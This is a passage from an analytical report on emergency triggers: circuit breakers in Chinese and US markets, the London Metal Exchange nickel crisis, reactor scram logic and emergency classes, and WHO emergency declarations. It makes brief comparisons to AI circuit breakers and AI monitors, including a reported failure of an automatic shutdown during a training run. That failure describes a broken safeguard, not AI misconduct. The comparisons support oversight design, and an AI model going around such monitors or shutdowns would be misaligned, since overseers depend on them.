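Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, using a model in which the breaker is the market's only flaw. The model has two investors, an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares. This is safe enough while the market is open, because the optimist can sell some shares to repay the loan if prices fall. Once the market closes, the optimist cannot sell and could end up owing more than the shares are worth. The optimist therefore has to sell the shares bought with borrowed money before the closure,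 and the only buyer is the pessimist.

While the market is open, the share price S is an average of two valuations:

S = 1 / (w₁/S₁ + w₂/S₂).

Here S₁ and S₂ are the prices that would hold if everyone were like the optimist or the pessimist, respectively, and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of total wealth. At a closure, the price drops to the lower of S₁ and S₂. If the optimist's valuation is 100, the pessimist's is 98, and the optimist owns 90% of the wealth, the price falls from 99.80 before the threat of closure to 98 at the closure. If they own half each, it falls from 98.99 to 98. The fall is larger when pessimists own less because their valuation then has little effect on the normal price.

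In their main numerical example, Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 5% and the daily volatility of the company's underlying value at 3%. A quarter of the way through the day, share-price volatility at the threshold rose to 6%, compared with a peak of about 3.2% without a breaker. With a quarter of the day left, it reached 4.5%. The model's breaker closes the market for the rest of the day, so these figures apply better to China's 7% threshold than to a 15-minute pause.

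The model also gives reason to doubt the usual way of choosing a threshold, which is to look up how often prices fell that far in the past. Past records of 5% falls come from a market in which nobody feared a halt at 5%. Chen and colleagues warn that a regulator who relies on them can badly underestimate how often the breaker will trigger, and so set the threshold too tight. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in 1976.

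### Did the Chinese breaker cause the falls?

Jian and colleagues tested for a magnet effect using second-by-second prices of CSI 300 futures. They compared 2,700 minutes of trading from the ten days before the rule began with 624 minutes from the four days under it, leaving out everything after the first halt on each day. They looked for jumps, which are price changes too abrupt to be ordinary volatility. They found 13 jumps before the rule, in 0.48% of the minutes, and 10 under it, in 1.6% of the minutes. The average jump size rose from 0.08% to 0.21%.

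To see whether the threshold mattered, researchers estimated how the chance of a jump in the next minute depended on the index's distance from it, allowing for recent returns, volatility and trading conditions. Each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance by about 1.2 percentage points, a large increase compared with the average chance of 1.6%. The link was stronger for downward jumps. Trading volume also rose near the threshold, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices hardly changed, which fits the theory that people were hurrying to trade.

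Other signs of a magnet effect were missing. Even within the last percentage point before the threshold, the price was about as likely to rise in the next minute as to fall. Excluding jumps, volatility didn't increase noticeably either. If there was a magnet effect, it took the form of sudden drops rather than a steadily accelerating slide.

To check whether prices jump more during any large fall, Jian and colleagues repeated the test on 19–26 June 2015, when the index twice fell by more than 5% and China had no market-wide breaker. The distance from an imaginary 5% threshold had no statistically significant effect on jumps, so they concluded that the breaker was the more likely cause of the January jumps.

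This evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect was −10.9 in January and −4.9 in June, both in the direction the theory predicts. The published significance levels imply standard errors of roughly 3.8 and 3.3, so the difference of about 6 has a standard error of about 5 and could easily be chance. The test also stops at the first halt, so it leaves out the minutes between the 5% and 7% triggers, when fear of being locked in overnight should have been greatest.

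Investors also had ordinary reasons to sell that week, although Jian and colleagues found no major news. A survey published on 4 January showed factory activity shrinking, the yuan was weakening, and a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Shares also kept falling after the regulator dropped the breaker, and the Shanghai Composite index lost more than 5% on 11 January and more than 6% on 26 January.

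Chinese shares would probably have fallen that week under any rules. The circuit breaker is more likely to have contributed to the second stage of each fall, which took six minutes on 4 January and about one minute on 7 January. These halts are harder to call false activations than the American halts of October 1997, after which prices recovered the next day.

Evidence from other markets is mixed too. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, report that real trading data support their model. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used S&P 500 futures data from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility rose faster and faster as the market approached a threshold. But volatility tends to rise anyway when share prices fall. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied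 nine halts in six countries in March 2020 and found that prices moved faster before reaching the limit, but that trading volume mostly fell, whereas in China it had risen.

### Better thresholds, and people who exploit them

Chen told Vereckey that China should have set a wider band than a mature market such as the United States, because Chinese share prices normally move more. A tight threshold doesn't calm a volatile market if any ordinary bad day can trigger a halt. Chen would also like regulators to look for direct signs that trading has broken down, instead of relying on price alone. This would reduce needless halts, but someone would have to decide which signs count, and it might be slower than a price rule.

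A formula can also use volatility instead of the price level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* describes a model in which a halt triggered by high volatility produces a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a set price. Hurried selling also raises volatility, so a volatility trigger may reduce the problem without removing it.

Speculators can also profit from a public threshold. Chinese exchanges limit how far most individual shares can move in a day. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* draws on research using account-level data from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, and describes speculators who push a share up to its daily limit and sell it the next day. A broad index such as the CSI 300 would be much harder to push in this way.

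### London's automatic limits on nickel

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the world's largest market for standardised futures on industrial metals. Its main nickel contract is for delivery in three months. In 2022, electronic trading ran from 1 a.m. to 7 p.m. London time. From January 2018, European rules required electronic exchanges to have an automatic way of limiting sudden price movements. The LME chose price bands similar to those on individual US shares, but without the five-minute pauses.

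The *Final Notice* (2025) on the exchange from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes two kinds of price band. A dynamic band limited how far the price could move from one trade to the next. A wider static band limited the total movement over a longer period. Staff could widen or switch off either band, but the software did not allow them to switch off the dynamic band while keeping the static one on.

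These bands were automatic, but staff could override them, and doing so had gradually become routine. Trading operations staff thought the bands were there to stop typing errors and faulty algorithms, so they moved a band if real buyers and sellers wanted to trade outside it. From March 2021 they sometimes switched the bands off when tin and copper prices were moving too fast for staff to keep up. No written policy allowed this. The team reported the practice as a risk in October 2021, but the exchange let it continue.

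An outside reviewer nearly exposed the weakness in early 2021. The reviewer's draft report found that the LME had no effective way to restrain prices in a volatile market. The LME replied that the reviewer didn't know about its static bands. This was true, because the exchange had hardly mentioned the bands in its own manuals and had never told the market about them. In its reply, the LME did not mention that staff sometimes switched the bands off.

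### A day of warnings

On Monday 7 March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, nickel opened at $29,770 a tonne and quickly rose enough to hit the static band, which no metal had ever done. Staff in Hong Kong, who monitored the market overnight, widened the band from $2,350 to $6,000 in several steps.

Their difficulty came partly from the bands' design. The bands were fixed in dollars, so they became tighter in percentage terms as the price rose, as the American point thresholds did in the 1990s. A $2,350 band allowed a move of nearly 8% at the opening price but would have allowed less than 5% at $50,000. So staff had some reason to think a band was out of date. But an abnormal rise could make any band look too narrow, and widening it to fit the latest price removed the protection when it was most needed.

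Much of the buying came from a short squeeze. Traders who had bet on a lower price had to pay more cash, called margin, to cover their growing losses. Those who couldn't pay had to buy nickel contracts to close their bets, which raised the price further and led to more margin calls. An independent review commissioned by the LME and published in January 2023 found that very large bets outside the exchange were a major cause. According to the FCA, the exchange could not see those bets at the time.

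The price was $50,300 by the close of electronic trading. Several member firms had been late with margin payments that morning, and a board member had told the Treasury that the metals markets were in "total disarray". A special committee met at 4 p.m. and decided against limiting the price of the three-month contract, because a limit might block a genuine price move and would be technically difficult, and because most members thought the price would probably fall. It instead approved measures for contracts close to delivery, which did not limit the three-month price.

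The committee was close to paralysis. It had the power to act, and it knew about the record price and the missed payments. In its defence, it didn't know about the bets made outside the exchange, and managers worried that a halt would only delay an even larger move. But it put off the decision without arranging for someone who knew its concerns to watch the market overnight.

### The night of 8 March

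The overnight team in Hong Kong usually had two people. They learned from a handover email that London staff had suspended the nickel bands several times during the day and that the Hong Kong team might have to do the same. Nobody told them that senior managers were thinking about suspending trading. The times below are in London time and come from the FCA.

| Time | Nickel price | Event |
|---|---|---|
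| 1:22 a.m. | $50,225 | Hong Kong staff email mailboxes that nobody monitors overnight |
| 2:54 a.m. | $53,980 | They send another email |
| 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | They switch off the bands |
| 5:04 a.m. | between $60,000 and $70,000 | They email managers in London to report it |
| about 5:30 a.m. | between $60,000 and $70,000 | A board member wakes up and sees the price on a phone |
| 6:07 a.m. | about $100,000 | The board member messages other senior managers, proposing to suspend trading |
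| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 7:30 a.m. | just above $80,000 | Managers meet and decide to suspend trading |
| 8:15 a.m. | not given | Trading stops |

The message that led senior managers to discuss a suspension came 78 minutes after the bands were switched off, and trading stopped more than two hours after that. In the first 79 minutes, the price rose by $41,365. At the static band's limit of $6,000 an hour, that rise would have taken almost seven hours.

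This doesn't prove that the bands would have prevented the crisis. Staff could have kept widening them, and the bets outside the exchange would have remained. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) records the exchange's reply that the FCA did not find the bands capable of preventing the disorder. But a slower rise would have given people in London more time to wake up and respond.

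The Hong Kong staff had senior managers' phone numbers but never considered calling. They saw switching off the price bands as a normal way to help people trade, and they thought the price should be left to the market. The exchange had trained them to spot technical faults but not to treat an extreme price as a danger in itself. It had deliberately kept its guidance on emergency calls vague so that experienced staff could use their judgment. That could have worked if it had also taught them to recognize an emergency.

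The override's second weakness was that the people who could declare an emergency didn't know the automatic protection was off. The managers who met on the morning of 8 March found out only around the following day. At the meeting, they could not consider switching the bands back on and had no reason to suspect that their own staff's decision had let the price rise so quickly.

### Cancelling the trades

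The managers wanted to stop trading before the exchange's clearing house demanded its next margin payments at 9 a.m. At that morning's prices, those payments would have totalled $19.7 billion, and the exchange feared several member firms would default. The LME suspended trading and also cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, with a total face value of about $13.4 billion.

The cancellations protected firms that couldn't make the payments they owed, at the expense of anyone who had sold at the higher prices. They could also make a future spike worse, because traders who sell during a spike help bring the price down, and they have less reason to sell if they expect the exchange to cancel their trades.

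The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, which had both lost profitable trades, challenged the decision in court. Macfarlanes' *FCA Fines London Metal Exchange in First Enforcement Action against RIE* reports that the High Court dismissed their claims. The Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The claims were for judicial review, so the courts decided only whether the exchange had used its powers lawfully. The rulings left it with wide discretion to cancel trades in a crisis, but they did not show that it had handled this one well.

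The FCA judged the exchange's preparations much less favourably. In March 2025 it fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. This was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK investment exchange. It found that the LME had not trained staff to recognise a disorderly market and had no adequate way of alerting managers overnight or written rules for suspending the bands. It also criticised the exchange for not disclosing until 19 May 2022 that staff had switched off the bands, even though the regulator had asked about them on 6 April.

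Nickel trading resumed on 16 March 2022 with a daily limit of 15% in either direction, the kind of rule that the special committee had turned down nine days earlier. The exchange did not reopen nickel trading during Asian hours until March 2023.

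## Nuclear plants: automatic shutdown, human declaration

London's limits on nickel prices depended on staff who could switch them off and hadn't learned to recognise an emergency. US nuclear plants leave less to the people on shift. Equipment can shut a reactor down in seconds without a human decision. A person still declares the emergency, but works mostly from a written list of instrument readings. The declaration alerts local governments and may lead to an evacuation.

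### How a reactor shuts itself down

A rapid shutdown is called a scram or a trip. Control rods stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In most US reactors, electric mechanisms hold the rods above the core, and cutting the power lets them fall in within a few seconds.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, describes one common system in its *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. Four sensors measure the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, each in a separate channel with its own wiring and power supply. In each channel, an electronic switch compares the reading with a set point of 2,385 pounds per square inch. If the reading is higher, the switch turns off its output, which opens a contact in each of two logic circuits. The reactor keeps running until a second channel also reads high. Each logic circuit then cuts the current that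 keeps its own breaker closed, the breakers open, and the rods lose power. Only one breaker has to work, because both are on the same power line.

Every link in this chain needs electricity to keep the reactor running. If a channel loses power, the effect is the same as a reading above the set point. The manual describes loss of input power as the system's most likely failure, and the system is designed so that this failure leads to a safe or at least an acceptable state. Engineers call this fail-safe design, and some proposals for AI circuit breakers include it too. By contrast, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, the training run continued.

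Emergency cooling can't be fail-safe in the same way, because pumps need power to run. According to an NRC review of a newer Westinghouse system, the signal for emergency equipment has to switch a relay on, whereas the signal for a scram switches the current off. The fuel still needs cooling after a scram because it initially produces about 6% of its full-power heat. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, the running reactors scrammed automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

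### Why two sensors must agree

Suppose that each of four sensors has a 1% chance of giving a false signal when nothing is wrong, and that the sensors fail independently. If any one signal can shut the reactor down, the chance of a false shutdown is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.94%.

If two must agree, a single false signal no longer matters, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ = 0.059%.

Now suppose that each sensor also has a 1% chance of missing a real danger. When one signal is enough, the system misses the danger only if all four sensors do, which has a chance of 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. When two must agree, the system also fails if exactly three sensors miss it:

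4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ = 0.0004%,

or about one in 250,000. The other voting rules work out as follows:

| Signals needed | False shutdown | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 4 | 3.94% | 0.000001% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.059% | 0.0004% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.059% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.000001% | 3.94% |

Requiring two of four sensors to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than relying on a single sensor. In the earlier example, there were only two AI monitors and both had to agree, which reduced false alarms but doubled the misses. Requiring three of four would be equally accurate overall, but it would cause more misses, which are the more serious error in a reactor.

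Testing makes a false shutdown more likely. Before checking a channel, a technician sets it to its tripped position, so a signal from any one of the three remaining sensors is enough to shut the reactor down. The chance of a false shutdown is then 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, about 50 times the normal figure. This is inconvenient, but the plant remains protected during the test.

The calculation is wrong if one fault can affect several sensors. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's misses comes from a shared cause that makes all four miss the danger, such as a technician calibrating them all wrongly. The chance of missing a real danger is then just over 0.1%, about 250 times the figure for independent sensors. Adding a fifth or sixth sensor would hardly help. If one in ten of each sensor's false signals also has a shared cause, the chance of a false shutdown rises much less, from 0.059% to about 0.15%.

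At the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983, the sensors and logic signaled for a scram, but both breakers stayed closed because the same kind of part had stuck in each. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The automatic system had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed the failure because an operator had ordered a scram at almost the same moment.

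The NRC review found a similar weakness in the electronic part that controls the current to the breakers. It estimated the part's failure rate from five known failures in about 90 reactor-years. On that estimate, the main cause of the shutdown system being unavailable would be both copies of the part failing together.

Separate wiring and power supplies protect against some shared faults. Copies of the same sensor can all miss the same accident, so plants also measure several different quantities. An accident that the pressure sensors miss will generally show up in another reading before it does intolerable damage.

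### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor scrammed about eight seconds after the pumps stopped. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

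Emergency pumps started adding water automatically about two minutes into the accident. Operators cut the flow back within a few minutes because a gauge seemed to show too much water in the system, and they had been trained not to overfill it. Steam gradually replaced the water around much of the core, and about half of the core melted. Staff closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. They declared a site emergency shortly before 7 a.m. and a general emergency at 7:24, more than three hours after the reactor shut down automatically.

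Very little radiation reached the public because the containment building held. The average dose to people in the area was about 1 millirem, less than the dose from a chest X-ray.

The automatic scram worked. The emergency cooling also started automatically, but operators could override it, and they made things much worse by using the override to undo a correct activation. They were not careless, since more than 100 alarms sounded in the early minutes and the gauge they relied on was normally a reasonable guide to how much water the reactor held.

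Paralysis only partly explains the delay in declaring an emergency. The operators had the authority to declare one and many of the readings they needed, but they didn't understand what the readings meant, so more authority would not have helped them.

After the accident, the NRC kept the override but restricted it. It told operators of similar plants to leave emergency cooling running until several readings met set conditions, including that the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could still turn off pumps that weren't needed, but one misleading gauge was no longer enough reason to do so.

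### The four emergency classes

The NRC also cited the accident as one reason for rewriting its emergency planning rules in 1980. Current rules require US plants to sort emergencies into four classes using emergency action levels, which are readings or events that place an emergency in a class. Plants can adapt the template in *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group. The table gives the broad meaning of each class, with two of the template's examples. The doses are those a release could cause outside the plant.

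| Class | Meaning | Radiation release | Failed scram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be getting worse | Over twice the plant's limit for an hour | The first attempt fails |
| Alert | Safety is, or may be, substantially worse | Over 10 millirem | Further attempts from the control consoles also fail |
| Site area emergency | Major failures of equipment that protects the public | Over 100 millirem | The failure also threatens cooling |
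| General emergency | Severe core damage, under way or imminent, that could breach containment | Over 1,000 millirem | No separate level |

Another set of levels depends on how many barriers have been lost. Radioactive material has to get through the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building to reach the outside. Losing either of the first two barriers is an alert, and losing any two of the three is a site area emergency. A general emergency requires the loss of two and at least the potential loss of the third. The director of the response can therefore classify many accidents without knowing what caused them.

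That would have helped at Three Mile Island, where the staff had the cause wrong. But the clearest radiation readings came only after about two hours, so radiation levels alone would not have led to a prompt declaration. Other readings might have, if someone had been comparing them with a list.

### Fifteen minutes to declare

*Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after operators have indications that conditions have passed an action level, and to notify state and local governments within another 15 minutes. The design goal for public warnings is to reach people within about ten miles of the plant roughly 15 minutes after officials decide to warn them. If every step takes its full time, people learn of the emergency about 45 minutes after the first indications, plus the time officials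 take to decide.

Fifteen minutes would be far too slow for a scram but is more acceptable for a declaration, which mainly gets people and equipment into position. When the NRC made the limit binding, it explained in the Federal Register (2011) that a delay of up to 15 minutes should have little effect on the overall response. In the earlier formula, this means the share of the benefit lost while a person checks is small.

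Under the regulation, plants must not treat the 15 minutes as a "grace period" for fixing the problem to avoid a declaration. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance repeats this, but it also treats an action level as no longer met if an operator promptly corrects the condition before the director has declared an emergency. For example, an operator might start a cooling pump by hand after it fails to start automatically. This avoids warning the public about a danger that has passed, but it also gives the plant a reason to delay declaring an emergency while it hurries to make the repair. The guidance is stricter about failed scrams, for which the director must declare an emergency even if a manual scram works moments later.

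Other rules favor declaring an emergency when staff are unsure how long a condition has lasted or will last. If nobody knows when a release began, staff must assume that it has lasted long enough to meet the threshold. If an emergency level requires a condition to last for an hour, the director should declare as soon as it seems likely to last that long. Some cut-offs are still arbitrary. A release at four times the plant's limit for 30 minutes doesn't meet the lowest emergency level for radiation, although it emits as much as a release at twice the limit for an hour.

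### Declaring on judgment

No list can cover every accident, so each class also includes other conditions that the emergency director judges to fit its definition. The director can also treat an action level as met if the plant seems about to reach it.

An emergency director may declare an emergency even if conditions haven't passed an action level, and normally must once they have. The harbour master, by contrast, can't act until the wind passes a set speed. The director's discretion is mostly to do more than the list requires, so it reduces missed activations without making the list much easier to ignore.

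More declarations do not always make people safer. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns that overestimating a threat can do harm, for example during an evacuation. More than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes near Fukushima Daiichi. An NRC study cited in the Federal Register found that, in some scenarios, people may be safer staying indoors if an evacuation would take more than a few hours. Separate emergency classes help because an alert can bring in staff and warn local officials without evacuating anyone.

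### The record since 1979

In 1980 the median US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic scrams per 7,000 hours (roughly ten months) of operation. By 2000 the median was zero. Few of the earlier scrams prevented an accident, so most were false activations, even though the reading had often passed its set point. Much of the improvement came from more reliable pumps, valves and controls, which disturbed the reactor less often. US stock exchanges, by contrast, responded to the needless halts of 1997 by moving the thresholds.

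The NRC also discourages needless scrams by adding inspections when a plant has more than three unplanned scrams in 7,000 hours. The count includes manual scrams, so a worried operator could hesitate to order one. Penalising false activations usually creates this problem when a person can also start the response.

The record on declarations is less reassuring. According to the Federal Register, the NRC found 13 cases between 2000 and 2009 in which a plant declared a real emergency too late or not at all. There were 104 reactors in service for most of that time, so the rate was about one case per 80 reactor-years. The NRC did not compare the 13 cases with the number of on-time declarations, so the figure doesn't show what share of declarations went wrong. All 13 cases involved the two lowest emergency classes, and none required action to protect the public.

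Plants reported high scores for classifying emergencies in drills. But drill participants know that an emergency is coming, while on an ordinary shift an odd reading usually has a harmless explanation. Drill scores are therefore weak evidence of whether staff would recognise an unexpected emergency. The NRC's commissioners had already asked for less predictable exercises.

The problem was also old. In 1985 the NRC warned plants about two seriously late notifications or declarations, and in 1995 it set a goal of 15 minutes. Plants later adopted the goal as a measure of their own performance, but late declarations continued. In 2011 the NRC concluded that it needed a binding rule.

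Even then, the NRC required plants to be capable of declaring within 15 minutes, but did not make every late declaration a violation. Operators may have more urgent work, such as protecting the core. The NRC can accept a delay if the plant could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented its cause, and if state and local authorities still had time to act. This flexibility is sensible because the crew has to run the plant and classify the accident at the same time, but someone must judge afterwards whether the delay was justified.

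### What stands behind a set point

Nuclear engineers can choose useful thresholds because they understand how a reactor behaves and have decades of records to check their calculations against. Accident studies, for example, showed that a long loss of electrical power contributed greatly to the risk of core damage at many plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore made the loss of all alternating-current power for 15 minutes a site area emergency. It also tells plants to check that each threshold lies within the range the instrument can measure accurately, because staff may not be able to tell an off-scale reading from a broken instrument. AI companies have no comparable record for the readings they might use as triggers.

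The staff on shift can't change these thresholds the way the LME's staff widened the nickel bands. A plant agrees its initial action levels with state and local governments, and the NRC must approve them. The plant reviews the levels with those governments every year. Replacing the whole scheme requires a change to the plant's licence.

Engineers are still revising the levels. The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) traces the guidance back to 1979 and lists five industry versions that the agency has endorsed, the latest from 2024. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* (2026) records a June 2026 industry question about how that version treats a boiling-water reactor that fails to shut down.

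The levels don't transfer easily to other designs either. The 2012 template excludes small modular reactors, partly because they contain different amounts of radioactive material. It also excludes large reactors with passive safety systems, which have their own guidance.

Whether a scram makes a reactor safer depends on the design. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators ran a test with some automatic shutdown signals disabled, then ordered a scram by hand. The control rods had graphite tips, which briefly increased the reaction in part of the core as the rods went in. Power surged and the reactor exploded. The scram contributed to the disaster because the designers had not made it safe in the unusual state the reactor had reached.

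US rules may become more flexible. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would let plants depart from the agency's general design criteria without seeking an exemption. Those criteria include the requirements for independent channels and fail-safe behaviour in shutdown systems. The proposal would also loosen emergency planning rules. The NRC estimates that the full set of changes would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, and its press release describes them as removing "unnecessary conservatism". Some existing rules are probably stricter than new designs need, but those designs have the shortest operating records, so engineers have less evidence for deciding which safety margins are safe to remove.

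## Pandemics: WHO declarations and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

Between 2017 and 2020, a disease outbreak could trigger two separate emergency responses. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, could use their judgment to declare an international emergency. The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, had also sold bonds that would release money if published counts of cases and deaths met conditions written years earlier. Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and then COVID-19 tested both. The two responses are not fully comparable, because a WHO declaration mainly brings attention and advice, while the bonds could only provide money. But it is rare for an official's judgment and a formula to be applied to the same emergency using much the same figures.

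### What countries must report

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country and govern how WHO learns of an outbreak. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) includes the current text. A country must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If an event qualifies, the country has another 24 hours to notify WHO.

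Annex 2 of the regulations contains a decision tool for working out what qualifies. For smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza, a single case is enough. For other events, including outbreaks of Ebola, cholera or yellow fever, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
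- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO.

The always-notify list works almost like an automatic trigger, because nobody has to judge how bad one case of smallpox might become. Some escalation rules for AI incidents use the same idea. But a list can only name known diseases, and COVID-19 first appeared as a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause. The 2024 amendments specifically mention such clusters, but countries still have to assess them using the four questions.

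One health ministry answers all four questions, so if it would rather not report an outbreak, it can find reasons to say no to several of them. Reactors also use a two-out-of-four rule, but their sensors are separate instruments.

Ministries often have reasons not to report an outbreak. The regulations discourage needless restrictions on travel and trade, but once an outbreak starts, other governments are under pressure to close their borders anyway. A country that expects this may be slow to assess its own outbreak. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a promise about what governments will do later affects behaviour now only if people believe it.

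### Who declares an emergency

WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern; notifying WHO of the outbreak doesn't make it one. The regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. They don't set a minimum number of cases, deaths or affected countries.

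The Director-General first consults the government of the affected country. If both think there is an emergency, the Director-General asks a committee of outside experts what WHO should recommend. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether an emergency exists. The Director-General makes the final decision in both cases. Until 2026, every Director-General waited for the committee to meet before declaring an emergency, and usually followed its advice. But in July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although nine of the 15 members opposed it.

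WHO's recommendations don't bind governments, and they expire after three months unless WHO renews them. A declaration doesn't close a border or release any money by itself. A false activation can still do harm, mostly to the affected country, which can lose flights, visitors and exports.

WHO has also faced complaints about declaring too readily. Its first declaration, in April 2009, concerned a new strain of swine flu that turned out to be milder than many had feared, and critics accused the agency of exaggerating the danger. The virus still killed well over 100,000 people by most estimates, so the declaration was not clearly a false activation.

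### From first warning to declaration

The table counts from the day on which WHO received or published a warning, or the government announced the outbreak.

| Outbreak | First warning | WHO declaration | Days between | Pandemic bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Did not exist |
| Ebola, Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Never paid |
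| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Conditions confirmed on day 108 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | Had ended |

The West African delay is the clearest case of paralysis. In June 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. Emails that the Associated Press later obtained show that WHO officials discussed a declaration that month but worried that it might anger the affected countries, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. By the time the committee met in August, countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. In 2015 a WHO-appointed review panel led by Barbara Stocking concluded that the delay was unjustifiable.

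In the 2018 outbreak, the emergency committee declined to support a declaration three times: in October 2018, when there were about 220 cases; in April 2019, when there were about 1,200; and in June, when there were about 2,100 and the disease had reached Uganda. At that June meeting, the committee called the outbreak an emergency for Congo and the region but held that it didn't meet the definition of an international one. Its acting chair explained that a declaration would achieve little and might lead countries to restrict travel and trade. The committee supported a declaration at its fourth meeting, in July, after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

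This failure differed from the one in 2014 because the committee met, considered the evidence and gave its reasons. However, the usefulness of a declaration is not part of the definition. The regulations do require the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic, so the committee's concern had some basis in the text. But if fear of travel bans can prevent a declaration, it may be hardest to declare an emergency for the most disruptive outbreaks.

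COVID-19 moved much faster. Chinese authorities confirmed only on 20 January 2020 that the virus spread between people, so the committee had little time to consider this most important fact before it met on 22 and 23 January. It split almost evenly, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. WHO had counted 581 confirmed cases. A week later the count was 7,818, partly because of better testing, and the committee supported a declaration almost unanimously.

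An independent panel led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the definition by 22 January. It also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration. They took stronger action once WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although that word then had no legal force under the regulations. Declaring the emergency a week earlier in January might therefore have changed less than one would expect from the case counts.

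### A higher level of alert, but no lower one

Until 2025 WHO could either declare an international emergency or not, with no level in between. Stocking's panel recommended an intermediate level so that WHO could sound an alarm earlier. The COVID-19 committee also asked for one, at the meeting where it split. In 2021 a review of the regulations suggested a separate public notice for events that needed an urgent response but fell short of an international emergency.

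An intermediate level could have worked like the alert class at US nuclear plants. It would have made the January 2020 decision easier for the WHO's evenly split emergency committee, which had to choose between a global alarm and none.

Negotiators turned down an "early action alert" for lesser events and instead added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid international action involving all parts of government. The amendments to the International Health Regulations that created this level took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments, so it isn't clear what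 a pandemic emergency would mean in those countries.

The new top level could still make the older declaration easier to use. A Director-General can now declare a regional outbreak an international emergency while saying that it isn't a pandemic emergency, as Tedros did in May 2026.

### The fast declaration of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province of eastern Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. A provincial laboratory then tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, and all were negative (WHO, 2026). On 15 May, the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the usual Ebola virus. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) warns that the widely used GeneXpert testing system cannot detect Bundibugyo virus.

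Two days later Tedros declared an international emergency. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the committee. Tedros had consulted both countries' health ministers and relied on the part of the regulations that covers cases where governments agree. Another paragraph of the regulations lists the committee's advice among the things a Director-General must consider, which leaves some room to argue that the committee should have met first. It met on 19 May and supported the decision, so the order made no practical difference.

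Congo had only eight confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains why the agency thought the true outbreak was much larger. Eight of the first 13 samples at the national laboratory were positive. Two travellers from Congo with no apparent link to each other had also tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours, which would have been very unlikely if the virus had been confined to a few households.

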